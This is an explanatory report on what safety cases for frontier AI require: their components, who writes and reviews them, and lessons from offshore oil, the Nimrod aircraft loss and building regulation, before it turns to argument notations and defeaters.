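# The workforce, tools and methods needed to use safety cases for frontier AI

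## What a safety case is and who must be able to use it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough in a stated setting. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator commonly must approve one before licensing a company to build or run a facility. Since about 2024, AI developers, academics and governments have been trying to apply the practice to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. Both definitions follow *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, Centre for the Governance of AI, 2024). "Safe enough" there means that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, so someone must decide what risk is unacceptable.

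Other definitions differ a little. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, quotes a Ministry of Defence standard that calls for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes "structured, defensible arguments" that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. All of them define safety for a particular setting rather than in general. The ministry's standard also implies a reader, since an argument has to be compelling and comprehensible to someone. If nobody outside the team that wrote a case can follow it, the case fails that standard, however good the engineering is. Assurance, the work of establishing and communicating justified confidence that a system has a property such as safety, therefore depends on the people who receive the case as well as on the developer.

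Safety cases became a pressing matter in September 2026, after a summer of security incidents involving AI agents at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.) The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only that stage of training and not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes that the company had already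 introduced. Given how little time had passed, OpenAI probably now uses the name for documents that still fall short of the ideal it described in September.

### Policies, checklists and model reports

Most large developers already have a safety framework, an organisation-wide policy for assessing and reducing severe risks. The evaluation organisation METR found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that these policies set out when the developer will test its models, and when it will halt development or deployment because its safeguards are not good enough. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each. A system reaches "High" when it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" when it could open up new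 ones. OpenAI also has a policy written around Californian and European law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Both policies apply to a whole class of models.

A framework describes what the company intends to do with all its models. A safety case has to establish whether a particular model, with its safeguards, is safe enough to release to particular users. A developer can draw on its framework to do this, for instance by arguing that the new model crosses none of the thresholds. But Buhl and colleagues insist that the developer must also justify the framework by explaining why a model below the thresholds poses no unacceptable risk. Otherwise a company could follow its own policy exactly and still release a dangerous model, because it had put the thresholds in the wrong place.

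Similarly, a completed checklist shows that the team took certain steps, but not that those steps were enough. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the list in OpenAI's September guidelines was a great improvement on current practice, but doubted that a developer who did everything on it would have a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

Buhl and colleagues prefer safety cases to checklists and fixed rules for frontier AI, on the grounds that experts have little confidence about which precise actions would make a system safe, that rules go out of date, and that developers hold most of the relevant knowledge. This seems right, but checklists and fixed rules are usually public and short, an inspector can apply them in the same way to everyone, and compliance takes little work to check. Each safety case needs its own review, and much of that review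 is a matter of judgement, so a regulator who gives up fixed rules needs more capable staff.

The closest thing to a safety case that developers already publish is the model report, often called a system card, which describes a new model and gives its test results. Buhl and colleagues think these reports arguably already contain a safety argument, which is that the model is too weak to do great harm. But the argument is implicit, so readers have to work out for themselves why those tests were the right ones and what scores would have been too high.

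### The four components in a small example

A safety case has four components. The scope is the system version, uses, safeguards and period for which the case holds. The objective is the safety requirement that the developer aims to show the system meets. The argument is a hierarchy of claims (statements that can be true or false) that together imply the objective is met. The evidence is the observations and documents that support the claims. The developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

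Buhl and colleagues illustrate this with a sketch for an imaginary system, and say they do not claim it would be sufficient or sound. The sketch covers a model with a trillion parameters, trained with 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which anyone with a free account can use through the developer's servers. A second AI system monitors for misuse and alerts staff. The case assumes that the developer controls access, so it would no longer apply if the developer let people download the model.

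The objective is a numerical limit on *p*, the probability per year that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Risk is unacceptable if *p* is 10<sup>-7</sup> (one in ten million) or more, so the developer has to show that *p* is below that.

To get there the developer uses an inability argument: the system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question, even if it or its users try. The developer divides this claim into several capability limits and argues that the system stays below each. OpenAI's three tracked categories will serve here as the limits, with "High" as the line that the system must not reach. Set against the claims that it would have to support, the evidence that Buhl and colleagues list looks like this:

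| Claim | Evidence | What would reopen the case |
|---|---|---|
| A system below all three limits meets the objective | Risk identification report with outside verification; expert consultation on where the limits belong | A route to mass harm that needs none of the three capabilities |
| The system is below the biological and chemical limit | Evaluation report with method, results and test script; report by outside red-teamers, who try to draw out dangerous behaviour | A better way of testing that reveals more capability |
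| The system is below the cybersecurity limit | The same two kinds of report, for cybersecurity tasks | New tools or prompts that lift the results to the limit |
| The system is below the self-improvement limit | The same two kinds of report, for AI research tasks | Signs in use that the tests understated the capability |
| The system will stay below the limits after release | Forecast of the gains from later enhancements | Gains beyond the margins that the developer allowed for |

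The last row accounts for gains in a model's capabilities after release, as users find better prompts and engineers write better "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. In the sketch, the developer allows for a year of such gains and for further training that uses up to a tenth of the computing power spent on the original pre-training. Once either limit is reached, the developer must write a new case.

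The first row is the weak one because tests can show that a model fails at certain tasks, but no test in the table yields a figure like one in ten million per year. Observing so low a rate directly is also impractical. Assuming a constant rate, a developer would need about thirty million years of operation without such an event to claim it with 95% confidence. The step from "below the limits" to "below 10<sup>-7</sup>" therefore depends on expert judgement. Buhl and colleagues expect early cases to avoid the problem by adopting looser objectives, either qualitative ones or the capability thresholds themselves. That is honest enough if everyone who reads the case understands that staying under a threshold is a stand-in for low risk.

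The number is also easy to confuse with confidence, which is how strongly the argument and evidence justify belief in the top claim. Two developers could both claim that *p* is below 10<sup>-7</sup> when one is nearly certain and the other is barely persuaded. Buhl and colleagues want developers to state their confidence in each claim and in the objective.

An inability argument works only while the model lacks the dangerous capability. In 2024 AISI judged that existing models lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, and that capability tests were enough to support a safety argument for those risks. It also thought that nobody could yet build a full case for much more advanced models. By November 2026 OpenAI was explaining why its training runs were safe largely by pointing to containment and monitoring, because it could not yet rely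 fully on its models being aligned, or behaving as intended. For a system like that, the developer has to argue that safeguards will hold or that the model will not misuse its capabilities. The methods for supporting either claim are much less mature than those for showing inability.

### From writer to reviewer to decision

Usually, the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer judges it, and a decision-maker such as a company board or a regulator acts on it.

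The writers must understand the system and how it could cause harm, and be able to design tests, interpret the results and arrange claims so that the objective follows from them. The last skill may be rarer than the others because machine-learning research gives people less practice in it. Writers who lack it tend to list test results and add a reassuring conclusion without showing that it follows. Buhl and colleagues advise developers to sketch the argument while they are still planning a training run, so that the team can find gaps before the design is fixed and keep the records that the case will need. After release, the writers must keep checking the case's assumptions. For example, if a case assumes that the model refuses harmful requests at a certain rate, the developer should measure the actual rate in use.

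The reviewer has to check whether the objective would follow if every claim were true, and whether the evidence supports each claim. Checking the evidence requires rerunning some of the tests as well as reading the safety case. For this, a reviewer needs access to the model, the power to demand information, expertise in both AI and risk assessment, and time. It is hard for a reviewer to have all of these and also be independent. Buhl and colleagues give the example of an ethics board, which is more independent than an internal safety team but has less time and less hands-on experience with the models.

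Weak reviewers miss mistakes and confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for a conclusion already reached. A poorly reviewed safety case may be worse than none, because the decision-maker believes that somebody has checked. Critics have long argued that safety cases create this false assurance. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective.

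OpenAI's arrangements of November 2026 are an example of the access outside reviewers might get. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the assessors as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they may see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the staff responsible, which would tell them much more than a published report. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, objected that the access falls well short of an employee's, and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety commitments. Transluce will see safety case documentation during a six-week engagement on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. On this account, the assessors will add evidence on particular questions, which is a smaller job than judging whether a whole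 safety case succeeds.

Decision-makers differ from company to company. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group may review the company's determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong, names Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust for high-risk cases, and several internal councils at Google DeepMind. Few members of such bodies can be expected to rerun an evaluation, but they need to understand what the case covers, how confident the reviewer is and which objections remain open. Without that understanding, a board may approve a wide release based on a case written for a narrow one, or take "passed review" to mean "proven safe". Board members also need the authority to stop a release, because their understanding is no use without it.

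Governments' authority is still undecided. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders had proposed that developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability threshold. The proposal does not settle who would enforce this or what part governments would play. A regulator that took on the task might both review the safety cases and make the decisions. It would then need secure storage for commercially sensitive documents, and would probably have to pay above the usual public scale to attract people who can read them.

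Using safety cases requires six things. The first is a method. Buhl and colleagues found no established way to build a case for systems whose inner workings nobody understands, and they expected experts to disagree about what an adequate case looks like. Second, writers and reviewers need standards of evidence that tell them in advance how much support a claim requires. OpenAI has called for "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", in a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Third, tools such as software and reusable templates can reduce the work of revising a case each time the model changes. The fourth and fifth needs are review procedures and trained reviewers. People with the training now work mostly for the companies whose cases they would have to judge. The sixth is institutions to carry out the assessments. Institute for Security and Technology's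 *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses one developer's blueprint for regulation, which assumes a system of private assessors that does not yet exist. With only about five frontier developers, government assessment might be faster and more independent. Policymakers still have to decide which of the two systems to build and fund.

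## What other industries needed to make safety cases work

The industries that already use safety cases also had to find people to write and review them, and often began looking only after an accident. Most of this experience is British. Nuclear power came first, when the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 introduced licensing that required safety cases in every phase of production, according to the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military aircraft. The Office for Nuclear Regulation now reviews the nuclear cases and recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates.

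Legislators wrote piecemeal rules for other workplaces, usually after an accident, prescribing exactly how employers should deal with each known danger. They could not keep these rules up to date as technology changed. After a review that Lord Robens led from 1970, the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set general goals that employers could meet in their own way. The Act did not require safety cases, but employers who choose their own methods need some way to show that those methods work, and safety cases spread through the high-risk industries. They became compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations under regulations made in 1992, for railways soon afterwards, for military aircraft in September 2002, and for high-rise housing in the 2020s.

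Car makers took a different approach. Feakins and colleagues point to ISO 26262, an international standard that sorts vehicle hazards into integrity levels. Engineers assess the risk from a hazard to find its level, which determines how much they have to reduce the risk. Self-driving cars also have UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for what a safety case should cover. Waymo, which runs robotaxis, published an account of its approach in 2023, and Buhl and colleagues cite it as a sign that safety cases have reached industries close to AI. Waymo is in much the same position as a frontier developer because it chose the method and made the argument itself, whereas the older regimes also have an outsider who can reject the argument.

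### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations in his report of November 1990, and the government immediately accepted all of them. The central recommendation was that every installation should have a safety case accepted by the regulator.

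At the time, the Departments of Energy and Transport shared the regulation of offshore safety. Cullen wanted a single body with its own specialist inspectors, inside the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. People in the industry doubted that HSE could manage this. The Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Operators Assess Cullen Report's Fallout* quoted a speaker at a conference a month after the report, who said that money would not be enough without a structure that let HSE recruit and keep people with offshore experience.

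*Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992) describes how HSE built its new Offshore Safety Division. Barrell ran the division, so he was not a neutral source. It opened in April 1991 with about 100 staff transferred from the two departments. A year later it employed 226 people, including 108 inspectors, and it aimed to have about 400 by April 1994. The government promised to raise its funding from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95.

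The legal changes came at about the same pace. In its first year the division enforced the existing rules on behalf of the Employment Department, and in March 1992 Parliament gave HSE the power to enforce them itself. A second Act protected offshore safety representatives from dismissal for doing their job. In November 1992 ministers made the safety case regulations, which took effect in May 1993. Existing platforms could operate without an accepted safety case until 30 November 1995. So the regulator had more than doubled its staff before any operator had to submit a safety case, and five years passed between Cullen's report and full enforcement.

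Some companies objected to formal acceptance because the rules for onshore chemical plants required operators only to supply certain information. Barrell replied that it would be inconsistent to make an operator demonstrate that a platform was safe and then decline to judge the demonstration. The operator had to show that it had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident and reduced the risks to the lowest level "reasonably practicable". This means an operator may leave out a precaution only if it proves that the money, time and trouble required are far out of proportion to the risk. The regulations also set submission dates early enough for HSE and the operator to discuss the case before anyone made an irrevocable decision.

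Most of the expense fell on the industry. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) estimated the companies' costs to the end of 1995 at £1.2–1.4 billion, including remedial work on the platforms as well as writing the safety cases. HSE had forecast between £1.2 billion and £2 billion. The £35 million a year for the people who read the cases was small by comparison.

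### What went wrong with the Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a very hot air duct in a compartment that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling. If so, nothing had broken, since the duct and the valve that released the fuel were both working as designed. The designers had introduced the danger in stages between about 1969 and 1989.

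The aircraft had a safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the finding of Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review of the loss, that the work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000. He concluded that with proper care the people preparing the safety case would have found the danger, and the aircraft would not have been lost.

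The Military Aviation Authority's manual goes through the errors. Several of them were plain misstatements about the aircraft:

| What the authors wrote or missed | The actual aircraft | Who could have corrected them |
|---|---|---|
| The compartment had a system to detect and put out fires | It had neither | Anyone who inspected the compartment |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews used it throughout flight, for extra air conditioning | Aircrew |
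| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps and worn sections, and some ducting had none | Maintenance staff |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | About 30 leaked each year in 1988, and one a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 | Maintenance staff, from their records |
| They missed the valve just in front of the compartment | Fuel from the valve could run back along the fuselage and seep in | Anyone who read reports of earlier refuelling incidents |

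None of these corrections needed advanced analysis. The people who flew and repaired the Nimrod knew most of the facts, but almost nobody at their base had heard of the safety case, and only one computer terminal, at a BAE site, gave full access to it.

The false claim about fire suppression probably did the most damage. As the manual points out, a reader who believed the compartment had a suppression system had less reason to think hard about how a fire might start there.

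Three organisations then had the chance to catch the errors. The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes what each did. BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the fatal hazard was both. At the 2004 handover meetings, its representatives gave the impression that the task was finished and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The ministry's project team had put a fairly junior person in charge without adequate supervision, did not read the reports carefully, and later marked the fatal hazard as "tolerable". QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting and approved BAE's work without reading any of the reports.

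The regime had an independent reviewer on paper, but nobody who was equipped to find fault with the case and saw that as their job. The ministry's team missed another chance to find faults when it failed to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the case. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, had described the general problem in a January 2008 article, which the manual summarises. A safety case regime needs people who can build an argument and people who can criticise one, and organisations tend to forget the second group.

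All this stemmed from an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. The safety case authors thought they were writing down what everyone already knew. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, later called the result "paper safety". He had found the same faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote enormous documents, partly to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether the consultants had followed the process, but not whether the argument was any good.

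The railways had already had similar problems with safety cases. Lord Cullen also led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999. A senior railway inspector told him that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". A former inspector said that auditors followed paper trails and that people seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate. Cullen began publishing his findings in 2001, the year BAE started work on the Nimrod.

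The government accepted 80 of the Nimrod review's 84 recommendations, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). This reform created the authority, which opened on 1 April 2010 as an independent regulator for every aircraft on the military register. Ministers rejected the other four recommendations, including one for a professional body for safety experts.

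Seven years after the review, the defence ministry had an independent regulator with real powers but was still short of people who could write a good safety argument. The authority's own audits found that safety cases too often contained evidence without connecting it to a claim, and that people did not understand what a good case required, especially when the forces were buying new aircraft. It commissioned a study, which reported in October 2016, and accepted the advice to endorse safety cases at key stages of a programme and before an aircraft joins the register.

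### A building regulator without enough specialists

After the fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in 2017, Parliament created the Building Safety Regulator for high-rise buildings in England. The regulator assesses safety cases for occupied buildings, in which the people responsible for a tower argue that they have the fire and structural risks under control. It also decides whether building work on a tower may start, a stage called gateway 2. The published figures on delay cover gateway 2, so they don't directly measure how long a safety case takes to assess. Gateway 2 is still a good example of expert review under strain, because a small pool of engineers and fire specialists has to judge whether somebody else's evidence is sufficient.

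The regime started in 2023 and soon had a huge backlog, according to Housing Today (2026). By August 2025, the median time to approve a new building was 43 weeks, and the regulator was approving only 39% of applications. The regulator had been assembling a team of specialists for each application, but it replaced this failing system with an "innovation unit". A year later, the median was 22 weeks and the approval rate was 91%, according to Fire Safety Matters' *Gateway 2 approvals continue to rise reports BSR* (2026). The regulator still misses the legal time limit.

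Other kinds of application take longer. For approvals the Building Safety Regulator (2026) gave in the twelve weeks to 28 June 2026, the median time was 35 weeks for repairs to the outside of existing towers and 28 weeks for work inside them. Some of the delay is because the regulator is only now clearing old applications. It had 1,505 gateway 2 applications in progress in total.

The staffing figures help explain the delays. The regulator counted 152 of its own staff who had worked on building applications, all of them regulatory leads, case officers or their managers. The building inspectors, structural engineers and fire specialists were among 493 people from outside organisations. Many of these people spend only part of their time on applications, and in the last week of June only 335 people, internal and external, were working on them. Under the new arrangement, 64 of the outside specialists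 work in the regulator's own teams, filling the equivalent of about 50 full-time posts. The regulator planned to have 72 such posts by September.

Applicants were struggling too. During the same twelve weeks, the regulator decided 237 applications for work inside towers, while another 299 were invalid or withdrawn. In June 2026, about three years into the regime, it was still issuing new guidance on how much detail applications need and where they commonly fall short. More reviewers would not have solved the whole problem, because when the people preparing the evidence do not know what the reviewer will accept, the reviewer spends time on applications that were never going to pass.

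HSE expanded its offshore staff ahead of a deadline, but it also ran the building regulator until early 2026 and launched a regime there that fell far behind. Part of the reason for the difference is that a building regulator deals with many small applicants, most of whom are new to it. Frontier AI would be more like the offshore industry in this respect, with a few large companies that can afford to prepare properly.

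### The evidence that safety cases work

HSE's 1995 evaluation of the offshore regime is one of the few attempts to measure what a safety case law achieved. It drew on five studies. Aberdeen University researchers surveyed senior managers, the workforce and compliance costs, and HSE examined its own assessment records and the risk figures in some of the safety cases.

The managers came from 21 companies, of which 16 operated oil and gas platforms and five owned drilling rigs. Most were positive about the regulations, saying they had made people think about safety in a more structured way and spend money where it did most good. Workers said they felt more confident. The managers also complained about bureaucracy, and drilling companies doubted that rules written after a fire on a big production platform were very relevant to them. Many companies hired contractors for the numerical risk assessment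 because they lacked the expertise themselves.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from safety cases. Nine of the 21 companies said that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Of the other twelve, ten named Cullen's report as the main influence, and some managers thought that the shock of Piper Alpha had done more than any law. HSE wrote of "evidence of a substantial reduction in risk", but that evidence came from risk figures in a limited number of the safety cases. Operators who want their safety cases accepted have an interest in showing that risk has fallen, so their estimates are weak evidence that the regime improved safety.

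The wider research is even thinner. Buhl and colleagues cite Habli and colleagues (2021) when they acknowledge that empirical evidence is scarce, and Rinehart and colleagues (2017) to show that practitioners view safety cases favourably. People who write safety cases for a living know the work well, but they are also likely to think it is worthwhile. Sujan and colleagues (2016) reviewed practice in six British industries, and AI researchers often cite them to show that the method is well established, but the Nimrod case showed that an established method can still be ineffective.

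Better evidence would be difficult to get. Major accidents are so rare that even if a law halved them, the difference might not show in the statistics for decades. The effect of safety cases is also hard to isolate, because governments tend to introduce them alongside new inspectors and equipment rules, when the industry is already frightened, and there is no comparable group of platforms without them. Testing the reviewers would be easier. Researchers could plant errors in a safety case, give it to several review teams and count how many each team finds. This would show whether reviewers can find errors, as the regime assumes they can, though not whether safety cases prevent accidents.

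### Leveson's criticism and the answers to it

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias because their authors start from the conclusion that the system is safe. In a good hazard analysis, engineers instead start by asking how the system could hurt someone.

The Nimrod fits this description almost perfectly. Haddon-Cave, who still thinks safety cases are invaluable, came close to Leveson's view when he said military cases tended to be self-fulfilling prophecies. He was also wary of Goal Structuring Notation, which sets out an argument as a diagram under a single top goal, that the system is safe. He warned that authors can start from that conclusion and fit the argument to it. He had seen diagrams yards long, and thought people took false comfort from their complexity.

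One answer is to change what the people writing a safety case have to argue. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid proposed that they should argue that "the risks are controlled", and should say where they are not yet controlled well enough. Haddon-Cave went further and wanted to rename the documents "risk cases". The ministry refused, and Feakins and colleagues report that industry authorities considered risk cases and rejected them. They raise this in response to some AI researchers' suggestion that a reviewer should read a risk case, which presents the argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. They object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. This is historically accurate but a weak objection to the suggestion, because a reviewer of an AI system could probably benefit from reading arguments for both sides, as a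 judge does.

Kelly answered that a healthy regime depends on someone other than the author challenging the case's claims objectively, since a strong case will survive and a weak one will be exposed. This accepts that authors will be biased and relies on the reviewer to correct for it. It works only if the reviewer is competent and actually reads the case, so Leveson's objection is strongest in a new field, where such reviewers are scarce.

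Feakins and colleagues also defend safety cases by arguing that her objection applies to badly written ones. They were replying to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who argued that safety cases harm developers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. In their view, a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and it becomes paper safety only when people start it at the end. This is a fair description of good practice, but the Nimrod team also had a safety management plan and failed to follow it. Supporters of safety cases need to explain why busy companies with a product to release would prepare them properly, and so far the most convincing reason is that a regulator might reject a poor one.

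### What carries over to frontier AI

Older industries can usually say in advance what they are building and how people will use it. In commercial aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each make a separate safety argument. The Military Aviation Authority thinks this works because airlines fly in a clearly defined and stable setting. It asks for a single, wider case for military aircraft because their tasks vary so much. The uses of a general-purpose AI model are even harder to define, since millions of people may use it in ways that nobody at the developer thought of. AI developers could easily repeat the error in the Nimrod safety case, which was wrong about how crews used the aircraft's air duct. They would need to involve the staff who monitor real use, as Haddon-Cave wanted aircrew and mechanics to help write military cases.

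Engineers also understood how the Nimrod could catch fire. Fuel burns when it meets a hot enough surface, so once somebody has noticed the valve and the duct, the remedy is fairly obvious. AI developers often cannot trace a dangerous behaviour to its cause. Feakins and colleagues doubt that many of the quantitative methods from older industries will work for AI, and note that the field has no settled list of hazards and no established standards from which to derive a particular system's safety requirements.

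Even so, they criticise AI researchers for relying too much on tests just before release. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not because test flights were completed without a crash. A developer should likewise give reasons for its choice of training data and model architecture, and keep a log of hazards from the beginning. The criticism seems right and the advice is practical. But an aircraft designer can calculate what a stronger wing will do, whereas a developer who removes dangerous material from the training data still has to test the model to find out how much difference that made. For now, a record of careful decisions will add less to a safety case for AI than to one for an aircraft.

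The "reasonably practicable" test is awkward to transfer for a similar reason. Feakins and colleagues recommend it for handling risks that nobody can eliminate. Offshore operators could apply it because they had rough estimates of how likely an accident was and how many people it would kill. If a developer cannot rule out a global catastrophe or estimate its probability, then almost any precaution or almost none might count as proportionate.

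Frontier AI also lacks the accident records that other industries have, though the RAF's Nimrod aircraft is a reason not to overrate them. The RAF had decades of data on fuel leaks, yet the Nimrod safety case used a figure that was far too optimistic. It also cited 30 years of successful flying as proof of safety. A new frontier model has no such history, and its developer may be tempted to argue that it is safe because earlier models did no great harm. That inference would be worse than the one in the Nimrod safety case, because the new model is more capable than the earlier ones.

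The biggest practical difference is speed. The Nimrod case took four years, and approval for a new tower now takes about five months. A frontier developer may have a successor ready in that time, so a review that starts only when the model is finished will often be too late to affect anything. Starting early would help with this and with what Kelly calls the "apologetic" safety case, where a company discovers a design flaw late and looks for excuses because it can no longer afford to change the design. Developers could also save time by reusing parts of an earlier case, but Kelly warned that when every case in an industry begins to look the same, the writers have probably stopped thinking about their particular system.

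The institutional lessons carry over much better. Whatever the technology, a reviewer has to read the case and check it against the real system, and needs the power to refuse it. Governments can copy how HSE hired inspectors and secured its budget before the first deadline. The transition period would be harder to copy. Existing platforms kept producing oil while HSE worked through their safety cases, which was tolerable because a platform in 1995 was about as dangerous as it had been in 1993. AI models would become more capable during a transition of that length, so a government would have to decide which new models developers could release before the reviewers were ready.

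## How safety arguments are built and which methods are missing

Inspectors who can refuse a safety case still need a way to find any weak step in it. Safety engineers therefore write the argument as a tree that shows every step. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) traces the demand for explicit arguments to the 1970s and the practice of organising them around claims and evidence to the 1990s.

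### From the top claim to the evidence

The claim at the top of a safety case, such as "this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk", is too broad to test directly. The writer breaks it into narrower subclaims and keeps dividing those until a document or test result can support each claim at the bottom.

Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is a notation for recording this. It has five standard steps, or "blocks", and three of them do most of the work in arguments about AI. Decomposition divides a claim into parts, for example one for each kind of attack. Substitution replaces a claim with one about something similar that is easier to check, as when a developer takes a model's failure on practice tasks to mean that it could not find real security flaws. Evidence incorporation connects a claim at the bottom of the tree to the test report or other document that supports it. (The other two are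 calculation and concretion, which makes a vague claim precise.)

Each step also needs a justification, which CAE records as a side claim. For example, dividing cyber risk into four kinds of attack works only if there is no fifth kind, and practice tasks can substitute for real ones only if they are realistic enough. Writers easily leave out side claims because they seem obvious, so a reviewer short of time should probably read those first.

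Bloomfield and Rushby want every step above the evidence to be deductive, meaning that if the subclaims and the side claim are all true, the claim above them must be true. In current practice, many steps are inductive. The subclaims make the claim above more likely, but it could still be false, and often nobody has written down how. When a writer cannot yet close such a gap, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding an unsupported side claim labelled "something missing here" to keep the gap visible while work continues. They do not expect the evidence at the bottom of the tree to provide certainty, so somebody still has to judge whether it is strong enough to treat a claim as true.

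Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) records the same kind of tree as CAE, but calls claims goals, the arguments between them strategies, and evidence solutions. It also has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications, and two kinds of connecting line. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses CAE because its diagrams are simpler. GSN has the longer record in some industries, and Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case written in it. The choice of notation hardly affects the quality of an argument, since a tidy diagram in either can contain steps that do not follow. It does affect training, because a reviewer who has learned one notation will be slower with the other.

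### Using doubts to test an argument

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of a safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types. Suppose a developer claims that a model cannot find security flaws, and cites its failure on a set of tests as evidence. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, as would happen if an outsider showed the model finding a flaw. An undermining defeater, such as a fault in the test software, casts doubt on the evidence. An undercutting defeater shows that the claim does not follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is good. For example, the tests might have run correctly but used flaws far harder to find than those attackers usually exploit.

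Engineers have always had doubts about their own arguments. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), they often deal with these doubts implicitly, so a reviewer cannot tell which ones they considered. Bloomfield, of the assurance firm Adelard and City, University of London, and Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, designed Assurance 2.0 partly to change this. They compare defeaters, the ways an argument could fail, to hazards, the ways a system could cause harm. Engineers search systematically for hazards and log them, and the people writing a safety case should do the same for defeaters.

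*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes the approach as three perspectives. In the positive one, the writers build the best argument they can. In the negative one, they look for defeaters and try to resolve each by showing that the doubt is mistaken or changing the system or the argument. The third deals with residual doubts, the unresolved ones that somebody must consciously accept. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest asking a separate team to write a countercase, an argument that the top claim is false. A countercase is easier to write than the original case because one strong defeater is enough.

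Their main example is a safety case that uses random tests to support a claim that a system is reliable, as some nuclear cases do. The analyst first offers as evidence that the system passed a certain number of tests. An unreliable system would eventually pass that many too if nobody counted its failures, so the analyst instead claims that the system passed that many tests in succession and that no other failures occurred. The next doubt is about how the testers knew a result was correct. Their procedure for judging results had worked well on the previous version of the system, but the requirements have since changed a little, and the old validation doesn't cover the changes. Both doubts are about the testing rather than the system itself, but together they remove much of the support that the original test report seemed to give.

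Bloomfield and Rushby regard a case as finished when its writers have dealt with every doubt they found and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. The second condition is hard to verify because nobody can show that a search found every doubt. Writers can also pad the list with weak objections and refute them all. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters. It proposes recording how serious each doubt is, why the writers included or dismissed it, and what they assumed in doing so, so that a reviewer can at least check the dismissals.

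Assurance 2.0 seems to be better known in papers than in practice. Barrett and colleagues report that no more than two of the 19 practitioners interviewed for the 2024 study named it as a way of gaining confidence in a case.

### A worked example: help with cyberattacks

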